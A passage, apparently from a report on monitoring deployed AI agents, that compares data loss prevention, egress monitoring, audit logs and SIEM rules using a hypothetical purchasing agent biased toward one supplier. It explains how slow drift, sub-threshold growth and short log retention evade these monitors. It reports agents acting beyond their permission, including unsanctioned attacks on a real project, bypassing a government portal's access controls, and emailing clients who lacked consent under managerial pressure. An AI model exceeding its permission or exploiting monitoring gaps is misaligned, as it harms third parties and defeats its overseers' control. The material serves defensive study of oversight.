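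Anthropic responded to the click farms by reviewing summaries of many interactions together. One step condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), and another reports on the overall pattern across hundreds of these summaries. When staff compared interaction summaries with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns reliable in practice, though harder to evaluate. However, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors that used similar summaries and found agents that operate computers substantially harder to monitor than chatbots, although its tasks were openly malicious.

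For the purchasing agent, detecting drift would depend on whether the summaries named the supplier. "Recommended an approved supplier for an order of printer paper" is accurate and complete enough for most purposes, but it omits the name. Even if the summaries included it, the model reading them would still have to count how often each supplier appeared and compare the counts with an even split. A short program could get those counts directly from the order book without reading any of the recommendations.

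## Data loss prevention and network egress monitoring

Data loss prevention (DLP) software and network egress monitoring examine message content and outgoing traffic. They can catch an agent that starts sending out customer records, but they will probably miss the purchasing agent's slowly growing bias toward supplier A, which is easy to find in the order book.

### How DLP software decides

In Microsoft Purview, a suite of data protection tools, for example, an administrator writes a policy made up of rules. Each rule has conditions, such as "the message contains a credit card number" and "the recipient is outside the organisation", and an action for messages that meet them. The action may be to block the message, hold it until a manager approves it, warn the sender, or only record the match.

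Many conditions depend on patterns. A credit card number has a fixed range of lengths and a last digit calculated from the others, so software can find strings of digits that look right and discard those whose last digit is wrong. Microsoft combines keywords, regular expressions (formulas that describe a pattern of characters), validation functions like this one, and a search for supporting evidence nearby. For instance, a long number beside the words "expiry date" is more likely to be a card number than one beside "parcel tracking".

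A pattern also matches numbers that belong to nobody. Exact matching avoids this by comparing the text with the organisation's own records. In the method that Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes, the organisation prepares a table of up to 100 million rows, with columns such as social security number, name and date of birth. A hash function turns each value into a code that is hard to reverse, and the organisation uploads only the codes. When an email contains something that looks like a social security number, the software hashes it and searches the table for the same code. If it finds one, it checks for that person's name or date of birth nearby, and gives the match a higher confidence level if either appears.

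Document fingerprints work similarly for standard forms. The administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and the software stores a hash that represents its wording, which it uses to recognise filled-in copies. Microsoft lets administrators choose how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. A lower setting catches more altered copies but raises more false alarms. The check misses password-protected files, image-only files and files over 4 MB.

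A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A rule that relies on labels doesn't need to examine the text, so its accuracy depends on correct labelling.

Administrators can train a classifier to identify content that has no fixed pattern or template. According to Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers*, the classifier identifies an item by what it is, not by particular elements in it. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* calls for people to select 50 to 500 examples of the category and 150 to 1,500 examples of other documents.

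Administrators can also base an alert on quantity. Microsoft's examples are more than 100 sensitive files accessed, or more than 25 MB of data sent out, within 60 minutes. Administrators can set the window from 60 minutes to 999 minutes (just under 17 hours), although the same guidance mentions an alert for ten emails over 48 hours, which is outside that range. For an email, the alert details include the sender, recipients, subject, matched rule and type of sensitive information found.

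Microsoft has since extended DLP to AI agents. The policies described in Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* still restrict content by its label or the type of sensitive information it contains, and do not assess the agent's choices.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

A label protects an email only if the software handling it enforces the label. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, failed to do so in early 2026.

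Organisations can set a DLP policy that keeps files and emails with a chosen label out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft acknowledges that the policy doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and that when a user uploads a file with a prompt, the DLP software checks only what the user typed.

TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails from users' Sent and Drafts folders despite the labels and DLP policies meant to prevent it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected. The news outlet Ada Derana reported that a notice on a support site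 for National Health Service staff in England attributed the fault to a "code issue". The health service said that no patient information had been exposed.

Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* quotes a statement from Microsoft that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact" and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is compatible with the press reports that Copilot processed emails the users had written themselves, even though the policies were correct.

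This was a failure of confidentiality, because Copilot used text it should have excluded. None of these reports suggests that its summaries favoured anyone. The failure is still a reason to be cautious about DLP reports in general, because a DLP report with no matches can mean that the check never ran.

### What egress monitoring records

A flow record summarises one network connection, much like a line on an itemised phone bill. It gives the addresses at both ends, the start and end times and the amount of data sent, but none of the content. Routers and firewalls can produce these records for all traffic that passes through them, encrypted or not.

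Flow records identify computers by numerical address, while domain lookups supply names. Before a program connects to a website, it usually asks a server to translate the site's name into an address. A log of these requests shows which machine asked for which name and when, but it is a poor way to count visits because machines store the answers for a while and reuse them.

Many organisations also route web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other machines. The proxy's log can tie each request to a user account. But for an encrypted connection, the log normally shows only the site's name and the amount of data transferred, not which page the user opened or what they typed.

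The proxy reads encrypted content by accepting the machine's encrypted connection itself, decrypting and inspecting what arrives, and opening a second encrypted connection to the real destination. This works only if the organisation has set up its machines to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs refuse such connections, and organisations often exempt sensitive sites such as banks from inspection.

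The two tools overlap once traffic is readable. Cloudflare, which sells network security services, compares customers' traffic with document fingerprints. Microsoft's DLP policies can cover data sent over the network to more than 34,000 cloud applications.

### The purchasing agent's traffic

Suppose the purchasing agent handles an order for 40 boxes of printer paper in month twelve. The agent's language model runs on an outside company's servers, as is common, and the proxy decrypts the traffic to the model.

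1. The agent's program looks up prices and delivery dates in the supplier database. The database is inside the network, so nothing leaves.
2. The program sends the order and the supplier data to the model. The egress monitor records a connection to an approved address, of the usual size and at a usual time. The DLP software inspects the text and finds prices that the organisation has cleared for this use.
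3. The model replies with a recommendation for A. This is incoming traffic, and the reply is about as long as one for B.
4. The program emails the recommendation to the buyer. The DLP software finds no card numbers, no values from the customer table and no restricted label, and the recipient is an authorised colleague.
5. The buyer orders the paper from A. If the buyer uses A's website, the egress monitor records a connection from the buyer's computer to an approved supplier.

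Neither tool has a reason to raise an alert at any step, and the monthly figures are no more suspicious.

| Monthly figure | Month one | Month twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations emailed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Emails containing protected information | 0 | 0 |
| Emails to unauthorised recipients | 0 | 0 |
| New outside destinations | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendations for A | 510 | 620 |

Only the last figure changes, and neither tool reports it. Even if recommendations for A were each 2 kilobytes longer than the others, the 110 additional ones would add only 220 kilobytes to the month's traffic, less than the size of a typical photograph.

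The fifth step leaves some trace of the choice. An analyst could count the connections from buyers' computers to each supplier's website and might notice that connections to A's site had risen. But buyers also visit these sites to track deliveries and query invoices, and the order book already contains the exact order figures. The trace would be more useful if the agent placed orders itself and the organisation kept no central record of them.

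A proxy log might also contain a clue to the cause, for instance if someone had used a specially written URL to plant the preference for A in the agent's memory. But nobody would have a reason to look for that clue until they suspected a bias.

### Why tuning doesn't help

Administrators can often adjust a tool to catch something it missed. Microsoft advises them to raise the match threshold for fingerprints if they get many false alarms, and to lower it if fingerprints miss real cases. Administrators can also change which people and locations a policy covers, or refine the definition of sensitive information.

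These changes affect how readily the software flags protected content. Suppose the software gives each recommendation a score for how likely it is to contain something sensitive, and flags those above a cut-off. If recommendations for A and B tend to get the same scores, the number of alerts doesn't depend on how many went to each supplier:

expected alerts = 1,000 × (share of recommendations scoring above the cut-off)

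If the cut-off were set so that 3% of recommendations exceed it, the administrator would get about 30 alerts in month one and about 30 in month twelve. Lowering the cut-off until 10% exceed it would produce about 100 alerts in each month without giving the administrator any more information about the bias.

A rule about the suppliers themselves is more promising. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* lists about 40 conditions that an email rule can use, including words in the subject or body, the recipient's domain and the size of the message, so an administrator could write a rule that matches supplier A's name. If every recommendation compares the two suppliers, the rule will match all 1,000 emails. If only the recommended supplier appears in the subject line, a rule for the subject line will match only the emails that recommend supplier A, which number 510 in month one and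 620 in month twelve.

But none of the listed conditions compares one count with another, so the administrator would have to rely on a threshold for A alone. Assuming 20 working days a month, A's count rises from about 25 a day to 31. A threshold of 30 a day would catch this, but it would also raise an alert on any busy day when 62 orders came in and the agent split them evenly. To measure A's share, someone would have to add a second rule for B, calculate the share outside the DLP software, and decide what share A ought to have. This would mean rebuilding part of the order book from emails, and they would only do it if they already suspected a preference for one supplier.

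Training a classifier also fails, because the administrator would have to collect at least 50 examples of biased recommendations, and nobody can tell from a single recommendation whether it is biased. A classifier trained on recommendations for A would learn to recognise recommendations for A and would flag the good ones too.

Decrypting more traffic has limited value for similar reasons. It would give the egress monitor the text of each request, including the suppliers' names, but someone would still have to count the choices and compare them with a reference.

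### Drift that these tools can catch

Some kinds of drift do change what DLP software and egress monitors check. Suppose the purchasing agent began supporting its recommendations with complaints from past customers, quoting their names and account numbers. An exact-match rule could flag the first such email. If the agent started copying in a consultant at another company, a rule allowing only approved recipient domains could block the message. If it started uploading whole supplier catalogues to a new analysis service, the new domain would appear in the lookup log and the extra volume in the flow records.

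If a biased agent also leaked data, the same rules would flag only the leak. An administrator might then fix the leak and leave the bias in place.

Recipients are harder to monitor when the agent is allowed to contact a large group. A rule can stop a sales agent from emailing anyone who isn't a customer. But if the agent is allowed to email every customer and gradually sends discount offers to fewer of them in one district, each message still goes to a permitted address. DLP software inspects only the messages the agent sends, so it misses the harm to customers who no longer receive offers.

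An agent can also reveal personal information without sending any obvious identifier. The TechRadar opinion article *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, written by the co-founder of a security company, describes a retailer's hypothetical AI sales assistant that has no access to personal details. When asked which customers are likely to cancel their subscriptions, the assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories into a list of specific people, though no names or card numbers leave the system.

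The example is hypothetical, and the author's company has something to sell. Whether DLP software would miss the list depends on how the list identifies people. The software could flag a list of customer numbers if the organisation had put those numbers in its exact-match table. A list of descriptions detailed enough to single people out would be much harder to catch.

### Growth below a threshold

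Volume thresholds have a particular weakness against slow change. Take the alert for more than 25 MB of protected data in 60 minutes, and suppose that an agent sends data at a steady rate around the clock. In month one it sends 2 MB an hour, and each month it adds another 2 MB an hour. By month twelve it is sending 24 MB an hour, twelve times as much as at the start, and it has never reached the threshold. Over twelve months of 30 days, it sends

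(2 + 4 + … + 24) MB an hour × 720 hours a month = 112,320 MB

or about 112 gigabytes. A burst of 26 MB in a single hour would have set off the alert.

Lowering the threshold to 10 MB an hour would catch this agent in month six, but it would also trigger an alert whenever someone legitimately sends a large file. Adding a limit on the monthly total works better. The agent would exceed a limit of 10 GB near the end of month seven, however evenly it spread its traffic. But the longest window Microsoft offers for these alerts is under 17 hours, so the organisation would have to compute the monthly total elsewhere.

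The number of matches can stay low in the same way. An agent that emails one card number a day will never trigger an alert set at ten matches in 999 minutes, but it will send 365 card numbers in a year. The organisation can set an alert for every match instead, but this is practical only if legitimate matches are rare.

Microsoft describes an option, introduced in August 2026, that lets administrators group all of a user's DLP events within a chosen period into a single alert, even if the events matched different rules. This makes it easier to notice several small events from one user. The option is off by default and groups only events that have already matched a rule.

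Reviewing old alerts by hand also works only while the alerts are kept. Microsoft keeps DLP alerts for 30 days in one dashboard and six months in another, so an investigator relying on either in month twelve could not compare the agent's behaviour with month one.

### An alert at the AI Security Institute

Egress monitoring exposed harmful behaviour by AI agents in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the agents' hacking skills. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

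The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It found that the agent had taken unsanctioned action against a real software project on the internet. Within an hour of the alert, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The alert worked because a single Tor connection was unusual enough to start an investigation. Nobody had to compare it with thousands of others or decide what share of an agent's connections should go through Tor. None of the purchasing agent's connections is unusual in this way.

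Even here, the alert came three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, so the monitoring was slower than the one-hour response suggests. AISI says its general monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now building such monitoring and tightening its controls on internet access.

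The network alert also revealed only a small part of what had happened. To find the rest, AISI used software to scan the transcripts of all 122 runs and had experts examine them. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, but two came from a run that used a model from a different developer.

An agent whose traffic looks ordinary may go unnoticed for longer. Another opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine contrasts AISI's response with the case of an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines. On 18 June the agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, twelve weeks later. The delay doesn't establish when OpenAI first noticed the problem. But a flow record of the access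 would probably have looked harmless, because an agent with that task would be expected to visit a government website.

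## Audit logs

An audit log records every action, including the harmless emails that data loss prevention software and egress monitors did not flag. An auditor could count the purchasing agent's recommendations for the year and find its bias towards supplier A, but only if the log entries name the supplier. Common default settings leave out the supplier's name.

### What an entry contains

Microsoft 365 Copilot writes an audit entry whenever someone uses it. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a complete entry for an administrator who used Copilot in Word on 13 December 2023. The entry gives the time, the administrator's account, network address and region, and the name of the open file, AboutElephants.docx. It also lists message numbers for the prompt and the response but not their text, so it would look the same whether the administrator had asked for a summary or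 a translation.

The second entry has a little more detail. It records that Copilot searched the web and read a file called Document1.docx, which had a sensitivity label. It also includes the model's name, but not the version. In the first entry, the field for model details is empty.

Microsoft's longer list of fields includes the agent's name and version, the model's version and publisher, and details of any policy that restricted access to a file. None contains the text of a prompt or response. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a consultant's guide, warns administrators about this in its instructions for searching the log.

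The wording is stored elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes separate compliance records in the user's mailbox, from which an administrator can extract and decode the full response. Microsoft also has a tool that "attempts to retrieve" the chat text for a logged event. An auditor who wants to know what Copilot recommended therefore needs access to both stores and has to match the log entries in one with the text in the other.

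Organisations that build their own agents choose what to log. Many follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes conventions for what software should record about its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to language models. Each span, the record of one operation such as a single call, must include the type of operation, the model's provider and, if available, the name of the requested model. The conventions also recommend recording some settings and the number of input and output tokens.

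The agent's instructions, the messages it receives, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless a developer turns them on. According to OpenTelemetry, this is because the content is often large and sensitive, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and the people who maintain a system shouldn't necessarily be able to read its users' data.

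The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository. In August 2026 TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reported that the version there was still in development and that content capture was still opt-in.

| Information | OpenTelemetry's default | Copilot audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the output | Left out | Left out, stored separately |
| User's prompt | Left out | Left out, stored separately |
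| Agent's instructions | Left out | No field |
| Tool calls | Name of the tool, without arguments or results | Plugins used and files accessed |
| Model version | Name of the model that replied | Has a field, which may be empty |
| Options the agent rejected | No field | No field |

Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, the purchasing agent's log would show a supplier search, one or more model calls and an email tool call for each order. If the agent had recommended B instead of A, these entries would be the same except for the times, identifiers and perhaps a small difference in token counts, so an auditor could read all 12,000 sets of entries without learning which supplier won any of the orders.

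Neither format has a field for options that the agent considered and rejected. A developer can partly make up for this by recording tool call results, since the rows returned by the supplier search show which suppliers the agent could have chosen, though not how seriously it considered each one.

### Missing entries

A log can also lack entries it should contain. In August 2025, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reported that Copilot could read a file and pass on its contents without the audit log recording the access. Pistachio, a security company, found the fault on 4 July while testing its own product, so the gap could arise by accident. The company later learned that another researcher had disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

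Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Pistachio that it did not plan to disclose the problem. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft did not inform the affected customers or the public. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found that the log entry correctly listed the files Copilot had read, but the fix doesn't restore earlier missing entries.

Changes to an agent can go unrecorded too. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions, including some related to publishing agents and to the logging settings. A gap like this could hide when a new version of the agent went live, which an auditor would want to know when trying to explain a shift towards A.

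Missing entries distort A's share if they fall disproportionately on A or B. If the log loses a tenth of the purchasing agent's entries at random in month twelve, A's share of the rest will still be about 62%. But if it loses a tenth of the entries for A and none for B, 558 entries for A and 380 for B remain, and A's share appears to be 59.5%. This could happen if entries above a certain size failed to save and A's product descriptions were longer. The simplest protection is to compare the log with the order book. If the book has 1,000 orders and the log has 938 recommendations, the auditor can look up the missing 62.

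### An experiment with an agent under pressure

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested an agent whose searches revealed more than its emails did. The experiment simulated a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. The agent's job was to email clients their quarterly performance updates. It could search a database of 415 invented contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send simulated emails.

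The firm was allowed to email only existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the version of the database used for most runs, 14 people met all three conditions. But the agent could search for and email anyone in the database, so its access controls would have permitted every breach. Under Hong Kong law, using personal data for direct marketing without consent carries a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a fine of HK$500,000.

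Voroshilov gave the agent one of two sets of instructions. One stated the purpose, including the three conditions, in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. Whenever the agent reported finishing, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The most forceful message included "I need a serious number by end of day." The manager never lifted a condition or named an ineligible group, and if the agent asked for guidance, the manager told it to use its judgement or gave a similar non-answer.

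Voroshilov measured two kinds of drift, both of which took place within a single run. In query drift, the agent searched for contacts beyond the authorised audience, and in action drift, it emailed someone outside that audience.

| Purpose | Complaints from the manager | Runs | Runs with query drift | Runs with action drift | People emailed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
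| Stated | Up to three | 15 | 15 | 2 | 14 or 31 |
| Stated | Up to six | 15 | 15 | 4 | 14 or 31 |
| Unstated | Up to six | 15 | 15 | 13 | 0 to 220 |

When the purpose was stated, the agent widened its search in every run under repeated pressure, but it usually refused to email the extra people it found. In one run, it told the manager that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". When the purpose was not stated, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs.

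The paper's summary compares those 13 runs with two breaching runs when the purpose was stated. Those two come from the condition with three complaints, but the unstated condition had six. With six complaints and a stated purpose, the agent breached in four runs, so the fair comparison is 13 with four. That difference is still large, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 experiments if the instructions had no effect. The difference between two and four runs could easily be chance.

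In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 131 (60%) lacked consent. The summary also gets this wrong, stating that 94% had no demonstrable consent. The 94% includes people who were ineligible for other reasons, such as not being clients.

Runs that emailed more people did not necessarily reach more eligible clients. The second-largest run emailed 115 people, including five of the 14 eligible clients, and the third-largest emailed 72, including three. A firm that counted emails would have seen an improvement even though most of its eligible clients received no update.

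The firm's records affected which condition the agent dropped. In the main database, it dropped the investor classification and kept the consent requirement. In another version, where dropping the classification would have added only 11 people, it dropped consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that the agent dropped whichever condition gave it more candidates and that legal seriousness played no part. The first result doesn't fit this well, because dropping consent in the main database would have produced a pool of 140 people, compared with 94 for dropping the classification. The agent may have been reluctant to drop consent unless dropping the classification added too few people.

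These results warrant caution. Voroshilov was the only author, scored the breaches alone, sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong and designed the controls that the paper recommends. The contacts and the manager's messages were invented. No run left the purpose unstated without also applying pressure, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each. Almost all the runs used one model, deepseek-chat. The replication was two shortened runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both widened the search to 227 people, and one had emailed 28 ineligible people by the time it reached its step limit. Voroshilov reasonably presents the work as proof that the failure can happen and makes no claim about how often it does. The code and logs are public, so others can check the work.

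Logged searches can give earlier warning than logged emails. A log of emails alone would have shown nothing wrong in 24 of the 30 runs with a stated purpose and repeated pressure, although the agent had gathered ineligible contacts in all of them. But query drift is a poor predictor of harm. An alert on every widened search would have gone off in all 30 runs, and only six ended in a breach. An agent may also have a good reason to search widely, such as checking why somebody is ineligible.

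### Human review of outgoing messages

For high-risk uses, Hong Kong's financial regulator requires a person to review a language model's output before it reaches the user. Voroshilov argues that such a review could not have caught these breaches. The fault was in the choice of recipients, and each email reported a correctly calculated return, compared it with the right benchmark and closed politely.

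This is true only of a reviewer who reads just the text. A reviewer who looked up the recipient in the database could have seen that the person was not a client or had not consented, and could have stopped that email without reading any others. The firm could also have checked its sent emails against the database afterwards, if nobody had changed the records since. The firm would need the search log only to find people the agent had considered but not emailed.

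The purchasing agent is harder to review. A buyer can check the prices, delivery dates and contracts for an order and find no fault with a recommendation for A, because A and B are equally good. Buyers already review every recommendation. Suppose 20 buyers each handle 50 orders a month, and in month twelve the average buyer receives 31 recommendations for A instead of 25. With an unbiased agent, at least one of the 20 buyers would receive 31 or more recommendations for A in about seven months out of ten. Even an attentive buyer would therefore have little reason to complain, and the buyers would have to pool their counts to establish the bias.

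Reviewing emails before they are sent is better suited to visible mistakes. In some runs, Voroshilov's agent put up to 50 addresses in one visible field, which revealed the clients' identities to one another. A person checking such an email could have noticed the problem at once.

### The minimum record

To recompute the purchasing agent's gap, G, an auditor needs to know, for each order, whether it went to A (xᵢ) and how likely an unbiased buyer was to choose A (rᵢ). Finding the cause takes a little more information.

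| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and date | 48211, 3 December | To match the order book and assign the order to a month |
| Account that made the recommendation | Purchasing agent | To exclude orders that people handled themselves |
| Supplier recommended | A | To set xᵢ |
| Suppliers available, with price and delivery date | A and B, both £18 and two days | To estimate rᵢ |
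| Supplier the buyer used | A | To check that the recommendation took effect |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Model 4.2, instructions 17, search tool 9 | To see what changed and when |

The log has to record the prices and delivery dates that the agent received when it made the recommendation, because someone may have updated the supplier database by the time an auditor checks it a year later. Leaving them out of the log can change the audit's result. Suppose in month twelve only A could deliver 40 of the orders in time. An unbiased buyer would then have given A those 40 and half of the other 960, or 520. The gap would be 100 orders, but an auditor who knew only the supplier's name would report 120.

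The version numbers help narrow down the cause. If A's share had jumped in the week of a model update, the auditor would suspect the update. A steady rise of one point a month across several versions would suggest something that changes continuously, such as the agent's memory of past orders. Recording the order in which the search listed the suppliers could also help show whether the agent tends to choose the first.

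The program that runs the agent should write the audit log, because the agent's own account of what it did is less reliable. Voroshilov therefore relied on logged actions and treated the agent's explanations only as evidence of how it behaved.

The simulated firm's software also shows how a log can mislead even when every entry is present. At first, the contact search ignored misspelled field names, so when the agent misspelled one in a search for eligible clients, the tool returned all 415 contacts. A log of the queries alone would show a properly restricted search, so the log also needs to include the number of results. In another error, the analysis counted blocked emails as sent, which reversed one of the findings, so each entry should record whether the action succeeded. Voroshilov discarded 51 runs because of faults in the simulation.

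Voroshilov recommends a ledger that compares, at each step, the authorised audience with the one the agent actually used. The other three recommended controls are a statement of the purpose in every turn, a restricted search tool and a check before each email. With all four in place, the agent did not email an ineligible person in any run. The ledger did not affect what the agent did, but it would have let the firm show a regulator which requests the agent had refused.

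The check before sending worked when it was the only active restriction, but nobody tested the restricted search or the repeated purpose statement alone. The experiment therefore doesn't establish Voroshilov's claim that each control tested was sufficient on its own.

### Privacy and cost

Recording more than the defaults has drawbacks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects them from 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The paper surveys reported problems and doesn't test any solutions.

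Privacy is one problem with activity logs. They may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and a record can identify someone even without a name because its times and details may fit only one person. One paper describes a trade-off between privacy and detail.

The purchasing agent's minimum record avoids most of this trade-off. It contains suppliers, prices and dates, and the organisation can leave out the buyer's name. A log of the searches in the Hong Kong experiment could also show the query drift without identifying anyone, using entries such as "current clients, any classification, consent given: 94 results".

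To find out whether a recruitment agent rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, an auditor needs to know each applicant's group, which is among the most sensitive information an employer can hold. Deleting this information protects applicants from misuse of the log, but also prevents anyone from measuring discrimination against them. An employer could keep it in a separate table, linked to the decisions by a code, and give only the auditor access to both.

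Another problem participants mentioned was the expense of monitoring long agent tasks and keeping people involved in the checks. But storage is cheap for an agent as small as the purchasing agent. At 300 bytes an entry, a year's minimum record takes up 3.6 megabytes. Even the complete text, at an assumed 50 kilobytes per order, takes up only 600 megabytes. A large service with ten million conversations a day would add 500 gigabytes daily at 50 kilobytes per conversation.

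Much of the cost is likely to be people's time. Rao and colleagues report difficulty logging across distributed systems and tracking performance over long periods. The evidence about one purchase may be split between the model provider, the agent's program, the email server and the order book, and somebody has to make sure all four use the same order number. A security information system can then search these logs together.

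Participants also raised the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data is easy to get. Token counts and response times are logged by default, so an organisation may watch those closely and conclude that its agent is working normally.

A serious weakness of a minimum record is that somebody has to decide in advance what to include. If the auditor later suspects that the agent favours A only for orders to one office, they can't check this from a record without delivery addresses. Keeping the complete text lets the auditor investigate more questions later. For large or sensitive systems in regular use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the log. The organisation could then keep the short record for years and delete the full text sooner.

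### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period.

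These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

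An employer with a recruitment agent would have a logging duty under these articles, but the purchasing agent's owner would not, because choosing between suppliers of printer paper is not on the list. However, Article 12 doesn't list the fields that most systems must record, so a log might meet the requirement and still omit something an auditor needs to measure a particular bias.

### How six months of logs can hide a year's drift

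Some products also keep logs for about six months. Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, once the customer has turned on paid logging for them. This is just short of six calendar months, which last at least 181 days. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives a retention limit of 180 days for records of administrative changes to Copilot agents, or 365 days with a more expensive licence.

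Suppose the purchasing agent's owner deletes each log entry after six months. An auditor who arrives at the end of month twelve will find entries only for months seven to twelve. A's share rises from 57% to 62% over those months, so the auditor sees a rise of five points. The true rise since the start of the year is 12 points, from 50%. The auditor can't see the entries from the first six months, when A received 210 orders above an even split, or any record of a change to the agent at the beginning of the year that might explain the drift.

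The problem gets worse if the audit comes later. The table assumes that A's share stays at 62% after month twelve.

| Time of audit | Months still in the log | A's share, first to last month | Visible rise | Orders above an even split in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 12 | 7 to 12 | 57% to 62% | 5 points | 570 |
| End of month 15 | 10 to 15 | 60% to 62% | 2 points | 690 |
| End of month 17 | 12 to 17 | 62% to 62% | None | 720 |

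By the end of month 17, the log no longer shows the drift, although the monthly harm to B is as large as it has ever been. An auditor who compares the agent with its own earlier behaviour will find no change. If the auditor compares it with an even split instead, the gap will be larger than at the end of month 12, but the auditor cannot tell that it grew gradually.

Keeping every entry for two years would solve this, though data protection law may not allow it for records about people. Monthly totals would also work and need less storage. Before deleting a month's entries, the organisation can save the number of orders, the number that went to each supplier, and the versions of the model and instructions in use. For the purchasing agent, 12 short rows a year, with no personal data, would show the whole rise from 51% to 62%. The totals can't be broken down further after the entries are deleted,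 so the organisation should save separate totals for large and small orders, and for any other group in which a bias could do harm.

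## Security information systems: rules and searches across logs

A security information and event management (SIEM) system can count the purchasing agent's recommendations across many log entries and alert somebody when supplier A's share exceeds a limit. However, a SIEM detects only what its rules describe, and the people who write those rules are mostly looking for attackers.

### How a SIEM works

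Firewalls, office computers, cloud services and other systems send logs to a SIEM in different formats, so the SIEM first converts the entries to a common one. This is called normalisation. For example, ASD's ACSC mentions that one log may call a field "src_ip" while another calls it "sourceAddress". For the purchasing agent, normalisation might mean recognising that "Supplier A Ltd" and "SUPP-A" are the same company. A count that missed one of these names would understate Supplier A's share.

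The SIEM then runs queries on the entries, on a schedule or when an analyst searches them. In Microsoft Sentinel, a widely sold SIEM, a scheduled rule runs a query at a set interval on the entries from a set lookback period, and raises an alert if the number of results passes a threshold. In Microsoft's example, two or three failed sign-ins in a minute suggest that somebody forgot a password, 50 could mean that a person is attacking the account, and a thousand probably mean an automated attack. An analyst who receives the alert can search the logs for whatever else the account did.

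Writing a rule to catch repeated failed sign-ins takes little knowledge of the business, because no honest user has a thousand failed sign-ins a minute. Writing one for a supplier's share of orders takes more, because that share has no such obvious limit.

### A rule for the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent's log reaches Sentinel with a field that names the recommended supplier. An administrator could write this query:

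```
PurchasingLog
| where Account == "purchasing-agent"
| summarize Total = count(), ToA = countif(Supplier == "A")
| where ToA > 0.55 * Total
```

The query selects the agent's entries, counts all of its recommendations and those for A, and returns a result only if A's share is above 55%. The administrator would set both the interval and the lookback period to 14 days and configure Sentinel to raise an alert if the query returns a result. At 50 orders per working day, each run covers 500 orders, so 276 recommendations for A would set off the alert.

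This query works better than a data loss prevention rule that counts emails recommending A, because a busy fortnight raises both of the query's counts and leaves the share unchanged.

A's share first exceeds 55% in month six, when the rule would count 280 recommendations for A in a fortnight. B has lost 150 orders by the end of month five. The alert is late, but it comes before most of the harm, since B would lose another 630 orders by the end of the year if nobody intervened.

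According to Microsoft's guidance, the threshold also applies to each run separately, "not collectively". An agent that gave A 54% of the orders every fortnight would never trigger the rule, although B would lose 20 orders each time and 480 in a year. Detecting this would require a lower threshold applied over a longer period.

### What the rule depends on

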